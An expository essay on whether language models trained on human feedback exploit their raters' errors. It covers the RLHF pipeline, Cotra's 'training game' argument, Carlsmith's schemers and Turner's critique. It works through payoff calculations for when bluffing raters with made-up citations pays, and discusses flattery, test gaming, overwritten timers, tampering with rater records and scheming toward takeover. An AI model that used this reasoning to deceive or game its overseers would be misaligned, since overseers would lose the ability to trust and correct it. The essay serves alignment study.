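# Whether AI Models Trained on Human Feedback Exploit What They Know of Their Raters' Errors

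## How human feedback becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write down what they want but people can recognize it, as with a helpful answer or a good summary. The version now standard dates from 2017, when researchers used it on simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and credited the method in its announcement.

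People who judge a model's outputs make mistakes, and training uses their mistaken judgments along with their correct ones. How these mistakes affect the model depends on the steps that turn judgments into changes to it.

### The pipeline

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. After this stage, called pretraining, the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; September 2026 edition) shows this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some remarks about the calendar. Further training on questions paired with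 good answers, called instruction tuning, teaches the model to reply.

Feedback training starts from the instruction-tuned model, which is called the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here, each action is a whole output.

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, is still the standard example of training a model on raters' judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and the dataset covered 33,000 prompts. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues write that such data can align a model with the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers,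 which they distinguish from any broader notion of human values.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output it tries, and people are too slow and expensive to supply them all. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would choose. The usual form comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons named after Bradley and Terry. The reward model gives each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

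$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. With a lead of 1, the higher-scoring output has about a 73% chance, and with a lead of 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the output the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. This expression has no term for whether the chosen output was correct. The fit is also far from perfect. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72% of the time, and those of new raters 70% of the time.

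The last step changes the policy. It produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters $\theta$ along the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(r(x,y) - b)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to output $y$. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The factor in front, which is the output's score minus a baseline $b$, sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. The baseline can be as simple as the average score in the batch. If four answers to a question score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1, and the update pushes the policy toward the first answer and away from the last.

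Left to run, this would chase the reward model's score wherever it led, including to strange outputs unlike any that the raters compared. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is the average over the new policy's outputs of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. An output that the new policy produces ten times as often as the base policy did contributes a term of $\log 10$, or about 2.3, to that average each time it comes up. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point and leaves less room to increase reward. Optimization pressure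 is how far training moves the policy to increase reward, and it strongly affects what happens to a rater's error.

One of many variants, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. But in every variant, the raters' choices are the only training signal the comparisons provide.

### Three rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are often all called "reward". Correctness, $R^*$, is what the developers want, measured by a standard they trust. Human judgment, $R^{\text{human}}$, is what a person with limited time concludes about the output. The proxy, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the number the training algorithm receives, usually from a reward model. Human judgment falls short of correctness because people take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors.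 The proxy approximates human judgment, so it inherits those faults and may add others.

The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues defined correctness, human judgment and reward separately. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, written by people with no time limit, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. The human judges were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes to decide whether a program was right and could run it on inputs of their own. In a pilot study, such students wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, all of them simple. The researchers therefore used a proxy for the students' judgment that rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests.

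Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum of any unbroken run of one or more numbers in a list. A model writes a tidy program that starts with a best sum of 0 and raises it whenever it finds a larger one. The program correctly returns 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 5 for the list 4, −1, 2. If those are the two simplest tests, the proxy is 1. A student tries a couple of similar lists and approves, so the human judgment is also 1. But for the list −3, −1, −2 the program returns 0 when the answer is −1, so it fails the full set of tests and its correctness is 0.

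If the program instead merely looks up those two lists and prints 6 and 5, the proxy still rewards it. A student who reads the code will reject it, so this time human judgment matches correctness and the proxy does not. A model can therefore fool the training signal without fooling a person, and evidence of one is not automatically evidence of the other.

The proxy approximated real raters fairly well. Wen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.59 between the proxy and the students' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one student's verdicts and another's. Correctness correlated with the students' verdicts at only 0.49, so in that setting the crude proxy predicted their approval better than correctness did.

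### Random and systematic error

Some of a rater's mistakes are accidents. The rater is tired, misreads a line or clicks the wrong button, and the next mistake is as likely to go the other way. A systematic error recurs in the same direction on the same kind of output, so that it can in principle be predicted. Write the score that rater $i$ gives to an answer as

$$s_i = q + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $q$ is what the answer deserves, $b$ is a bias that all the raters share (unrelated to the baseline above) and $\varepsilon_i$ is rater $i$'s own random slip.

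Suppose ten raters score an answer that deserves 5 out of 10, and their errors are independent, with no shared bias and a standard deviation of 2. Each rater is typically off by about 2 points, but their average is typically off by only $2/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.6, because errors upward and downward mostly cancel. With a thousand raters, the figure falls to about 0.06. If the raters instead make no random errors but all add 2 points because the answer sounds confident, their average is 7, whether there are ten of them or a thousand.

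When raters vote between two answers, pooling their votes can make a shared error worse. If each of ten raters independently picks the better answer 70% of the time, the majority picks it about 90% of the time (settling ties by a coin toss). But if each rater has a 70% chance of picking the worse answer on some class of questions, because it sounds more assured, the majority picks the worse answer about 90% of the time. A developer who collects more votes on those questions to be safe gets labels that look cleaner but are wrong more often.

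Fitting a reward model also pools raters' judgments. Independent errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a shared bias is fitted in the same way as a real preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a wrong answer that wins 70% of its comparisons with a right one gets a score about 0.85 higher, since $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$.

Raters do share some biases. Lambert lists several that reach finished models through preference data, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, and answers that agree with what the user already believes. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the task itself can create a bias, because asking raters to select text that satisfies certain constraints can lead them to favor evasive answers with little content.

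An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that many judgments are also less settled than the pipeline assumes. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices, but on a fifth of the trials the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice in 91% of those trials, and some went on to praise the rejected response. This is evidence that preferences are weakly held, but it is weaker evidence of systematic error, since the swaps did not favor any particular kind of answer. In a second experiment, Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing the clearest comparisons left most of the signal intact, while reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which also depends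 on which comparisons are mislabeled.

### Who grades in 2025 and 2026

People supply less of the reward than the name RLHF suggests. Developers now use several *graders*, meaning sources of reward, whether human or not. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes human feedback from verifiable rewards and from rubrics.

Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or running code against tests. Developers train reasoning models mainly with these rewards, and Lambert notes that many have dropped the KL penalty altogether. Human preferences still play a part in this training. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model with the clearest published account, was trained at large scale on checkable problems, then in a final mixed stage that also used preference reward models.

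A rubric is a checklist for one task or prompt, and a language model acting as judge usually decides which items an output satisfies. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used such checklists in medicine and science as an alternative to preference-based methods. Rubrics can also supplement a test. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in mathematics that penalizes spurious reasoning steps that a right-or-wrong reward would miss. In *Autorubric* (2026), experts had curated the criteria, about seven per prompt, but a small Gemini model from Google did all the scoring. This cost roughly $12 for 50 training steps, less than any team of human raters would cost.

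Language models also stand in for raters by choosing between two outputs. Lambert reports that academic studies find machine-made comparisons perform about as well as human ones, but that the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Those laboratories do not publish their full training methods, so outsiders cannot tell what share of a current model's reward comes from people. Even where machines do the scoring, people wrote many of the tests and criteria and may have left something out.

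Automatic graders are cheap and exactly repeatable, so they suit experiments on whether models exploit a grader's errors, but they make different errors from people. Wu falsely told fifteen language-model judges, without explicit social pressure, that they had preferred the other response. Nine of them accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, whereas human raters had let most swaps pass. Under explicit social pressure, the median judge gave up its own correct account 91% of the time. Wen and colleagues also observe that training exposes a model to the proxy and not to the person behind it, so a trick learned against the proxy has to carry over before it fools anyone. A model gaming a unit test is evidence that training can find a grader's weak point, but it doesn't establish whether training would find a human rater's.

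### Two claims

Two claims about this process are easy to confuse. The first is that training on raters' judgments leads models to exploit the raters' errors, so the policy shifts toward outputs that people approve but should not have. Casper and colleagues count this among the fundamental limits of RLHF, arguing that a reward model learns what people approve, never what is actually good. The second claim is that models exploit raters' errors because they know about them. This claim is central to the argument that a model "playing the training game" would earn more reward than an honest one.

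The program that mishandles negative numbers could result from a rater-pleasing habit or from explicit rater modeling. It is a habit if such programs happened to turn up, earned reward and became more common without the model representing anything about the people who would check them. It is rater modeling if the model represented the fact that raters try two or three easy lists, and left out negative numbers for that reason. The reward is 1 in both cases, and the policy gradient strengthens whatever produced the output. A rise in wrongly approved programs is therefore evidence that the model exploits raters' errors, but it leaves open whether the model knows about them. The two explanations can be distinguished by changing the model's beliefs about the raters while keeping the rewards the same. A model that chose its output by thinking about the raters should start handling negative numbers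 once it believes that they check for them, whereas a model acting from habit should continue to mishandle them.

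## The argument that a model which understands its raters earns more by exploiting them

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that training on human feedback would push a capable model to exploit what it knows about its raters. Her essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, on the blog Cold Takes, describes an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people working at a computer. Magma then uses reinforcement learning to train Alex on tasks that range from math puzzles and games to software and business advice. People judge much of this work, though automatic scores supply some of the reward.

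Cotra assumes that this kind of training is enough to produce a model that could transform science. She also assumes that Magma races to build the most capable model it can and takes only obvious safety measures, such as penalizing bad behavior when someone notices it. Her assumptions about Magma's conduct are a starting point for discussion, not a prediction of how companies will behave.

### The premises

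Cotra doesn't number her premises, and the third below is mostly implicit, but the argument about raters runs roughly as follows:

1. Training on a wide range of tasks, with people judging much of the work, gives a model a detailed understanding of its raters' psychology, including their biases and what they fail to notice.
2. On some of those tasks, deceiving or flattering the raters scores higher than honesty.
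3. A model with this understanding can often recognize which tasks these are.
4. Reinforcement learning favors whichever policy earns more reward.

Training therefore favors a policy that looks for tasks where deception or flattery earns more reward, and behaves well on the rest. Cotra calls this "playing the training game." The model makes its behavior look as desirable as possible to its trainers, and knowingly disregards their intent where following it would earn less reward.

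Cotra expects a model like Alex to have plenty of evidence about its raters. Their feedback shows what they look for, what they understand and which biases they have. Developers want an assistant that understands people, so they are unlikely to hide this information. A model that can do machine-learning research would also know how people design reward signals and the web pages where raters enter scores. Cotra compares Alex to an English major who knows how a professor's political biases affect the way he or she grades essays, and she thinks Alex would probably understand its situation in more detail than the student does.

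Her examples of dishonesty that raises a model's score vary in how much lying they involve. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by concealing that the Earth goes around the Sun. Raters may also reward charm, as customers tip a friendly barista more. And they may overlook some harms. A model managing a supply chain could improve its daily efficiency while making it more vulnerable to a rare shortage, and raters would see only the improvement.

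If every rater likes flattery, a habit of flattering is enough to exploit that. Understanding raters becomes useful when the highest-reward output varies by rater or task. Cotra gives a reason to expect this in the essay's *Appendices*, where she considers the proposal that developers use many different raters and situations so that errors cancel out. She writes that a model can get by on simple heuristics when the set of tasks is narrow, and that careful developers might even arrange for honesty to be the heuristic that works. On a very diverse set, she argues, memorized heuristics cover fewer cases, and a model does better by working out afresh what each task rewards. If she is right, diversity meant to average out bias could encourage explicit rater modeling, but she offers this as a conjecture, without experiments.

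Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related claim the same year in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In item 20, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of raters' answers therefore anticipates their mistakes and correctly predicts higher scores for outputs that trigger them. Yudkowsky calls this a fact about the environment, not the optimizer, so a better learning algorithm wouldn't remove the problem. He gives no data for the claim. The word "compactly" matters because a model can apply a short description of an error to new cases, but would have to learn unrelated errors one at a time. The claim doesn't imply that a model will pursue approval. In item 16, Yudkowsky denies that training hard on an exact objective makes a system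 represent that objective internally and go on pursuing it.

### When exploiting an error pays

An invented example, which is not Cotra's, shows what knowledge of the rater is worth. A model doesn't know the answer to a history question. If it admits this, it scores 0. If it bluffs with a confident answer and a made-up citation, it gains 1 when the rater believes it and loses 3 when the rater catches it. Suppose it bluffs only when it predicts that the rater will believe it, and let $p$ be the share of these predictions that turn out to be correct. Its average score from a bluff is

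$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 3 = 4p - 3$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 75%.

Now suppose that half the raters never look up citations and believe 95% of bluffs, while the other half usually look them up and believe 25%, so that raters overall believe 60%. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart loses an average of 0.6 per bluff, so it does better by always being honest. With the same raters, a model that can tell them apart, perhaps from how they phrase their questions, can bluff only to the careless ones and gain an average of 0.8 per bluff.

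If every rater believed 90% of bluffs, telling raters apart would add nothing, and a model that always bluffed out of habit would gain 0.6 per bluff. Even if raters differ, the model doesn't need to think about them as people. If careless raters write shorter questions, policy gradient training can make the model bluff after short questions. Explicitly modeling raters would have an advantage with an unfamiliar kind of rater, where the old cue is missing but the model can still reason about who is likely to check.

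The 75% threshold depends on the payoffs. If the penalty were 9 instead of 3, the model would have to be right more than 90% of the time. The threshold falls if raters punish honesty. If admitting ignorance scores −1, bluffing is better whenever $4p - 3$ is greater than −1, which requires a success rate above 50%. In Cotra's example of the medieval Church, the raters punish the true answer, so even a model with a poor understanding of them might do better by lying.

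### More careful raters

Cotra argues that hiring better raters, an obvious remedy, gives the model an incentive to find manipulations that work on more thoughtful people. In the history example, suppose the developer replaces all the careless raters with careful ones. A made-up citation now loses 2 on average. But if citing a real book that doesn't support the answer gets past careful raters 80% of the time, it gains 0.2 on average. The model earns less from bluffing than before, but its bluffs are harder to detect.

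The *Appendices* discuss a more elaborate remedy, in which well-informed people judge how honestly the model treats less-informed ones. For example, Alex might answer questions from people who believe that the Earth is flat, while people who know better assign the reward. Developers could extend this into a chain, with sixth-graders judging answers to third-graders, ninth-graders judging answers to sixth-graders, and so on, hoping Alex learns to always be honest in case someone better informed is checking. Cotra accepts that this would probably stop some kinds of deception, but objects that the chain has to end somewhere. A model that understood the scheme could work out who Magma's best-informed available raters are and tailor every answer to them. Those raters could still be wrong, as the best scholars of the 1400s were about astronomy.

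Cotra concedes more to methods that leave the model uncertain about who is rating it or whether an opportunity is a trap. In the history example, a bluff that works on ordinary raters 90% of the time gains 0.6 on average. If one opportunity in five is a trap that always catches the model, the success rate falls to 72% and the average bluff loses 0.12. Cotra agrees that such uncertainty may often make Alex less manipulative. But she expects Alex to pick up cues about its raters and about which situations are staged, and she notes that flattery works on almost everyone. A model that discovered a security flaw using knowledge no human had could also be fairly sure that nobody had planted it. All these replies except the one about flattery depend on the model understanding its situation better than its trainers anticipate.

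Cotra's claim is about the model's incentives, and it allows that better supervision could help a great deal. She expects ordinary safety measures to eliminate most problems unrelated to an AI takeover, including prejudiced speech and damaging mistakes such as deleting a codebase.

### The tie argument

Cotra also argues that removing opportunities for deception can at most make honesty earn as much reward as playing the training game. If training includes even a few tasks on which the model could realize that deception would increase its reward, a policy that is honest except on those tasks will earn more than one that is always honest. If developers eliminate every such task, the two policies earn the same. Cotra suspects that training would still be more likely to produce the policy that plays the training game, but she does not defend that view in the essay.

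The history example supports this if the model judges its chances correctly and doing so doesn't reduce its reward. On each task it can compare the expected value of a bluff, $4p - 3$, with the 0 for honesty, and choose whichever is larger. Having the option to bluff can never lower the model's average, because the model doesn't have to use it. The example also shows that developers can reach a tie without correcting every error, as long as the model never has a better than 75% chance of predicting one successfully.

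A model that misjudges its chances can earn less than one that never bluffs. Suppose it thinks a bluff has an 85% chance of success when the true figure is 70%. It bluffs and loses 0.2 on average. Further training should correct the mistake, but if no bluffs are profitable, the model will just learn to stop bluffing.

An honest policy can also earn more reward than a gaming one if looking for opportunities to bluff takes time and attention. Suppose that checking each task for an opportunity lowers reward by 0.01, and that each opportunity adds 0.8. The search then raises average reward only if more than one task in 80 offers an opportunity. If only one in a thousand does, the gaming policy gains an average of 0.0008 per task from its bluffs and loses 0.01 by looking for them.

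Nobody has measured these drawbacks in the kind of model Cotra imagines. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, makes a rough calculation for a model that seeks reward in order to gain power later. If such a model needs ten steps of reasoning to decide to do well in training, and its network can perform at most ten thousand in sequence, the decision uses at least 0.1% of the computation it could have spent on the task. Carlsmith adds that deception usually takes extra work, since a liar has to invent details and keep them consistent. But a helpful and honest model also has to understand what people want and believe, so it would do part of the work of modeling its raters anyway. Honesty can therefore earn more than exploitation when opportunities to exploit raters are rare, hard to find or easy to misjudge, although a more capable model would probably find them more easily and misjudge them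 less often.

### Seeking reward for itself or as a means

The argument so far does not explain why a model would want reward. Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of model that understand their training and aim at reward, which he calls playing the "training game", a term he takes from Cotra. "Reward-on-the-episode seekers" value some part of the reward process for itself, where an episode is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to optimize. "Schemers" seek reward as a means of gaining power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Carlsmith thinks careless human feedback would plausibly lead advanced models to play the training game in some form. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than people and was trained with standard methods.

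Carlsmith also describes models that pursue the task their trainers specified, and models that pursue some other goal without playing the training game. A model that bluffs from habit could belong to this last group.

A schemer might even exploit its raters less than a reward seeker does. In the history example, a reward seeker should bluff whenever its chance of success is above 75%. A schemer might decline to bluff even at 80% if getting caught could lead to retraining and spoil its longer-term plans. Cotra makes a similar point in the *Appendices* about more blatant acts, such as altering the records that raters see. A model that cared about short-term reward might take the risk, while one with longer-term goals might not.

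Cotra regards mild manipulation during training as tolerable. If Alex only told white lies, slanted its answers toward its raters' politics and put more effort into what they could measure, she would not consider this an existential threat, and she notes that students, employees and politicians do such things all the time. She worries about how the strategy generalizes once Magma puts many copies of Alex to work and people no longer understand most of what the copies do. She argues that a model that had learned to maximize reward would eventually expect to get more of it by seizing control of the process that assigns reward than by pleasing the people in charge of that process. This step requires a far more powerful model than the argument about raters does, so one can accept that argument and still doubt the takeover. Cotra says she isn't confident of her conclusion even under her own assumptions.

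### Whether honesty comes naturally

When Cotra says that Alex has an incentive to play the training game, she means only that doing so would earn more reward than the alternatives. Training might not produce that policy, and in the *Appendices* she responds to several arguments that it would produce an honest one instead.

One objection is that honesty is simpler, since a liar has to keep track of both what it believes and what it has told others. Cotra accepts that this could be decisive if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception. She thinks it would earn significantly less, because people's blind spots are large, and she notes that people do lie when the stakes are high enough, as undercover agents do. Her concession matters for the tie argument, because if developers did eliminate nearly all the opportunities to gain reward by deception, honesty and deception would earn almost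 the same, and simplicity could then favor honesty.

Another argument is that a model might learn early, while it is still bad at deception, that cheating is wrong, and keep that attitude as it becomes more capable. Similarly, most adults learned as children not to steal, and they don't steal even when they could get away with it. Cotra replies that a model might pick up many other attitudes early in training, such as curiosity, and she doubts an aversion to cheating would survive consistent rewards for deception. She also rejects the comparison with a child, because a model already knows a great deal about the world, and perhaps about reinforcement learning, before feedback training starts.

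Some researchers also point out that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, often generalizes better than theory suggests. Cotra thinks this mostly shows that gradient descent is good at producing models that earn high reward, which is not reassuring when high reward and good behavior diverge.

She does describe evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, such as recognizing red, and choose a reward that should encourage it to use that ability, such as one for approaching red objects. They would then have to predict correctly a specific thing the model would do instead, such as approach purple objects. She would want to see many successes of this kind, across different domains, before trusting anyone's prediction that a powerful model won't play the training game. This standard puts the burden of proof on people who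 expect training to miss a policy that earns more reward. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, disputes the view of reinforcement learning behind this standard.

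## Whether gradient descent finds policies that maximize reward

Even if exploiting raters earns more reward than honesty, training might not produce a model that exploits them. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward changes a model without becoming its goal. A model may also never try an exploit that would increase reward, in which case training can't reinforce it. And gradient descent may favor honest policies for reasons unrelated to reward, such as simplicity.

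### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In the policy gradient formula, reward only sets the size and direction of a change to the model's parameters. The model does not need to represent, predict or pursue the reward. Turner proposes calling it a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" suggests something pleasant that a learner must be pursuing. He imagines a trainer who presses a button to give reward whenever an AI puts trash in a can. The AI's computations at those moments concern trash and cans, so the updates strengthen those computations. If the AI later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because no update has strengthened a tendency to pursue button presses.

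Turner does describe how a model could come to seek reward. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may strengthen that thought along with the eating. Similarly, a model that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward could become more reward-seeking. Turner expects such values to stay secondary, though he cannot rule out stronger ones.

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing reward seekers, just as evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes without producing organisms that aim to do so. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies reward in training. If a maze has one goal and the goal is the only red object in it, training selects as strongly for approaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

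Human raters reward the answers they approve of. Suppose they approve the correct answer to 95 questions out of 100 and a plausible wrong answer to the other 5. A policy that answers correctly earns 95 points, and one that gives whatever looks right to raters earns 100. On the 5 questions where the policies differ, the updates favor the answer that looks right. Turner's argument is a reason to doubt that the model will care about the points, but not that it will learn to give the 5 wrong answers.

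In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of first learning to predict its environment. Even these methods can produce a model that uses reward as a guide. For example, the left of two levers might give a reward of 1 and the right 0, with the rewards occasionally swapping. A network without memory learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after a swap until further training corrects it. A network that receives its recent rewards as input can learn to change levers after a few failures, without further changes to its parameters. The same training method can produce either network. Turner is right that reward is not a model's goal by definition, but a particular model may still pursue it.

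Cotra's argument does not depend on such a definition. Cotra considers a version of Alex that wants to help people. If Alex simply acted on this goal, it would earn less reward than it could, so training would keep pushing it either to give up the goal or to play the training game despite having it. If it kept the goal and played the game, it would behave the same way in the lab as a model that wanted reward or something else entirely. Turner's objection therefore matters more for what a model does after training than for whether it exploits its raters during training.

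### Exploits the model never tries

Turner also questions whether training would find the policy with the highest reward. Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on that policy, but only under conditions that amount to considering every option. One of them, value iteration, repeatedly updates the estimated value of each situation using the estimated values of the situations it can lead to. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, this algorithm would eventually send the learner there to take it. People's learning doesn't force them to try the drug, and Turner expects the same to be true of AI systems in the real world.

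A policy gradient learns from the outputs that the policy produces. If an exploit has probability $q$ of appearing in an output, it appears at least once in $N$ outputs with probability $1-(1-q)^N$. In 100,000 outputs, an exploit that appears one time in 10,000 is almost certain to appear, while one that appears one time in 10 million has only about a 1% chance.

Turning up occasionally may not be enough, because rare outputs contribute little to the average update. Suppose a model chooses between an exploit that scores 1 and an ordinary answer that scores 0, and picks the exploit with probability $q = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is a number that training adjusts. Expected reward is then simply $q$, and its gradient is

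$$\frac{dq}{dz} = q(1-q)$$

This is 0.25 when the model picks the exploit half the time. When it picks the exploit one time in 10,000, the gradient is about 2,500 times smaller, even though the model has more reward to gain.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general result of this kind. For a prompt $x$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{STD}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

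where $V$ is the expected reward, $L$ is the length of the output in tokens and $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The last factor depends on the standard deviation of reward across the outputs the model would produce. If nearly all of them score the same, the gradient is close to zero, even when some rare output would score far higher.

Razin and colleagues tested this on seven text-generation datasets with two small, older models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts led to outputs with almost identical low rewards, and reinforcement learning improved those prompts less than others. Learning could be extremely slow even in controlled experiments that ruled out insufficient exploration as the cause. Raising the learning rate or sampling more randomly did not adequately fix the problem, but a little supervised training did. On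 some datasets, supervised examples for 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them. The experiments did not involve exploits, but they suggest that a few demonstrations of an exploit in the instruction-tuning data could enable reinforcement learning to find it.

How much this protects raters depends on the exploit. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. The same should be true of elaborate deception. If a scheme takes ten steps and the model has a 10% chance of taking each one, it will complete the scheme once in 10 billion attempts on average. A flattering remark takes only one step, and human writing is full of flattery and misplaced confidence, so the base policy probably produces both often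 enough for training to reinforce them.

Researchers have mostly studied this limit as an obstacle to learning useful skills. *CPGD* (2025) argues that the base model largely determines what reinforcement learning can explore, and *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) says it is unclear whether current methods do more than sharpen the base model. Developers have strong reasons to overcome the limit. In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), rewriting a model's prompts in response to its failures allowed models that control robots to learn tasks at which they had never succeeded, and it sped up training on difficult coding tasks. Better exploration of this kind could find exploits as well as solutions.

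Exploits can be hard to find even when researchers want a model to find them. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers assembled about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, but found it harder than they expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a propensity to cheat from one problem to another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily in supervised training.

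If a model generalizes in this way, it can learn an exploit it has never tried. All its outputs depend on the same parameters, so reinforcing mild flattery may make bolder flattery more likely before any rater has scored it. If the model then tries something bold and succeeds, the success would immediately further reinforce whatever inclination led to the attempt, and a later penalty might not undo that. Cotra's *Appendices* make this point about blatant acts such as editing the records that raters see.

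Knowledge of raters could matter even if a habit learned without it would eventually get as much reward. A model that predicts what a rater is likely to miss might find a good exploit on its first attempt, whereas a model without that knowledge would have to find it by chance. The advantage would be greatest for exploits that the base policy rarely produces. But training could strengthen this kind of reasoning about raters only if the model had some initial tendency to do it.

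### Relying on training to favor honesty

Cotra replies to particular arguments that gradient descent might favor honesty even when it could find a dishonest policy that earns more reward, and she also gives a general reply. She thinks it is "dangerous and brittle" to count on a training method being able to create a transformative model but somehow missing an obvious strategy that earns more. Gradient descent may well be suboptimal, she writes, but probably not "in the particular ways that would be most convenient to us."

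Cotra's answer is persuasive for exploits that a model samples often and that reliably earn more reward. Each success pushes the policy toward the exploit, and a bias toward honesty would have to outweigh all those pushes. Her answer also gives some reason not to rely on poor exploration, since a model that can find difficult scientific results can probably find difficult exploits. But she is describing an alternative that is salient and earns more "predictably and consistently", so her answer doesn't cover exploits that are too rare for the model to sample, or that earn barely more reward than honesty. It also doesn't show what motivates the model, because a model can adopt the higher-reward behavior without caring about reward.

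Gradient descent might miss a dishonest policy because it changes a model in small steps, and a model would probably have to lie badly before it could lie well. In the history example, bluffing increases the average reward only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time, so training would discourage a less skilled model from bluffing before it got that good.

This protection works only if raters catch clumsy attempts. They are unlikely to punish a slightly warmer tone or a little extra confidence, so a model could gradually increase either one and gain reward at every step. A model could also learn to predict people through honest work, such as clearing up their misunderstandings of a scientific subject, and start deceiving them only after it could predict them well.

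A preference for models that reason less would not clearly help either. The extra reasoning Carlsmith attributes to schemers includes deciding to play the training game, but a model that flatters people out of habit doesn't make that decision.

### Specification gaming without a wish for reward

By 2025, language models were often finding unintended ways to pass tests, and people asked Turner whether this meant reward was the optimization target. He replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that "reward hacking" covers two different behaviors. In reward optimization, a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function to return the largest possible number. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as a program that just returns the answers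 the tests expect. Turner thinks the behavior people have observed is almost purely specification gaming, including the frequent corner-cutting of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The two can be hard to tell apart. In the comments on the essay, one reader mentions a model that was supposed to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer to return zero. Another answers that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, and not part of the function. A third thinks OpenAI's o3 does "want" to solve the task, where "solve" means something closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, but doubts that o3 would seize the reward signal if it could.

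A model's written reasoning may not settle whether it is trying to maximize reward. If a model writes that it should do something to get higher reward, it may value reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also just be using "reward" to mean doing well, or imitating text about how AIs think.

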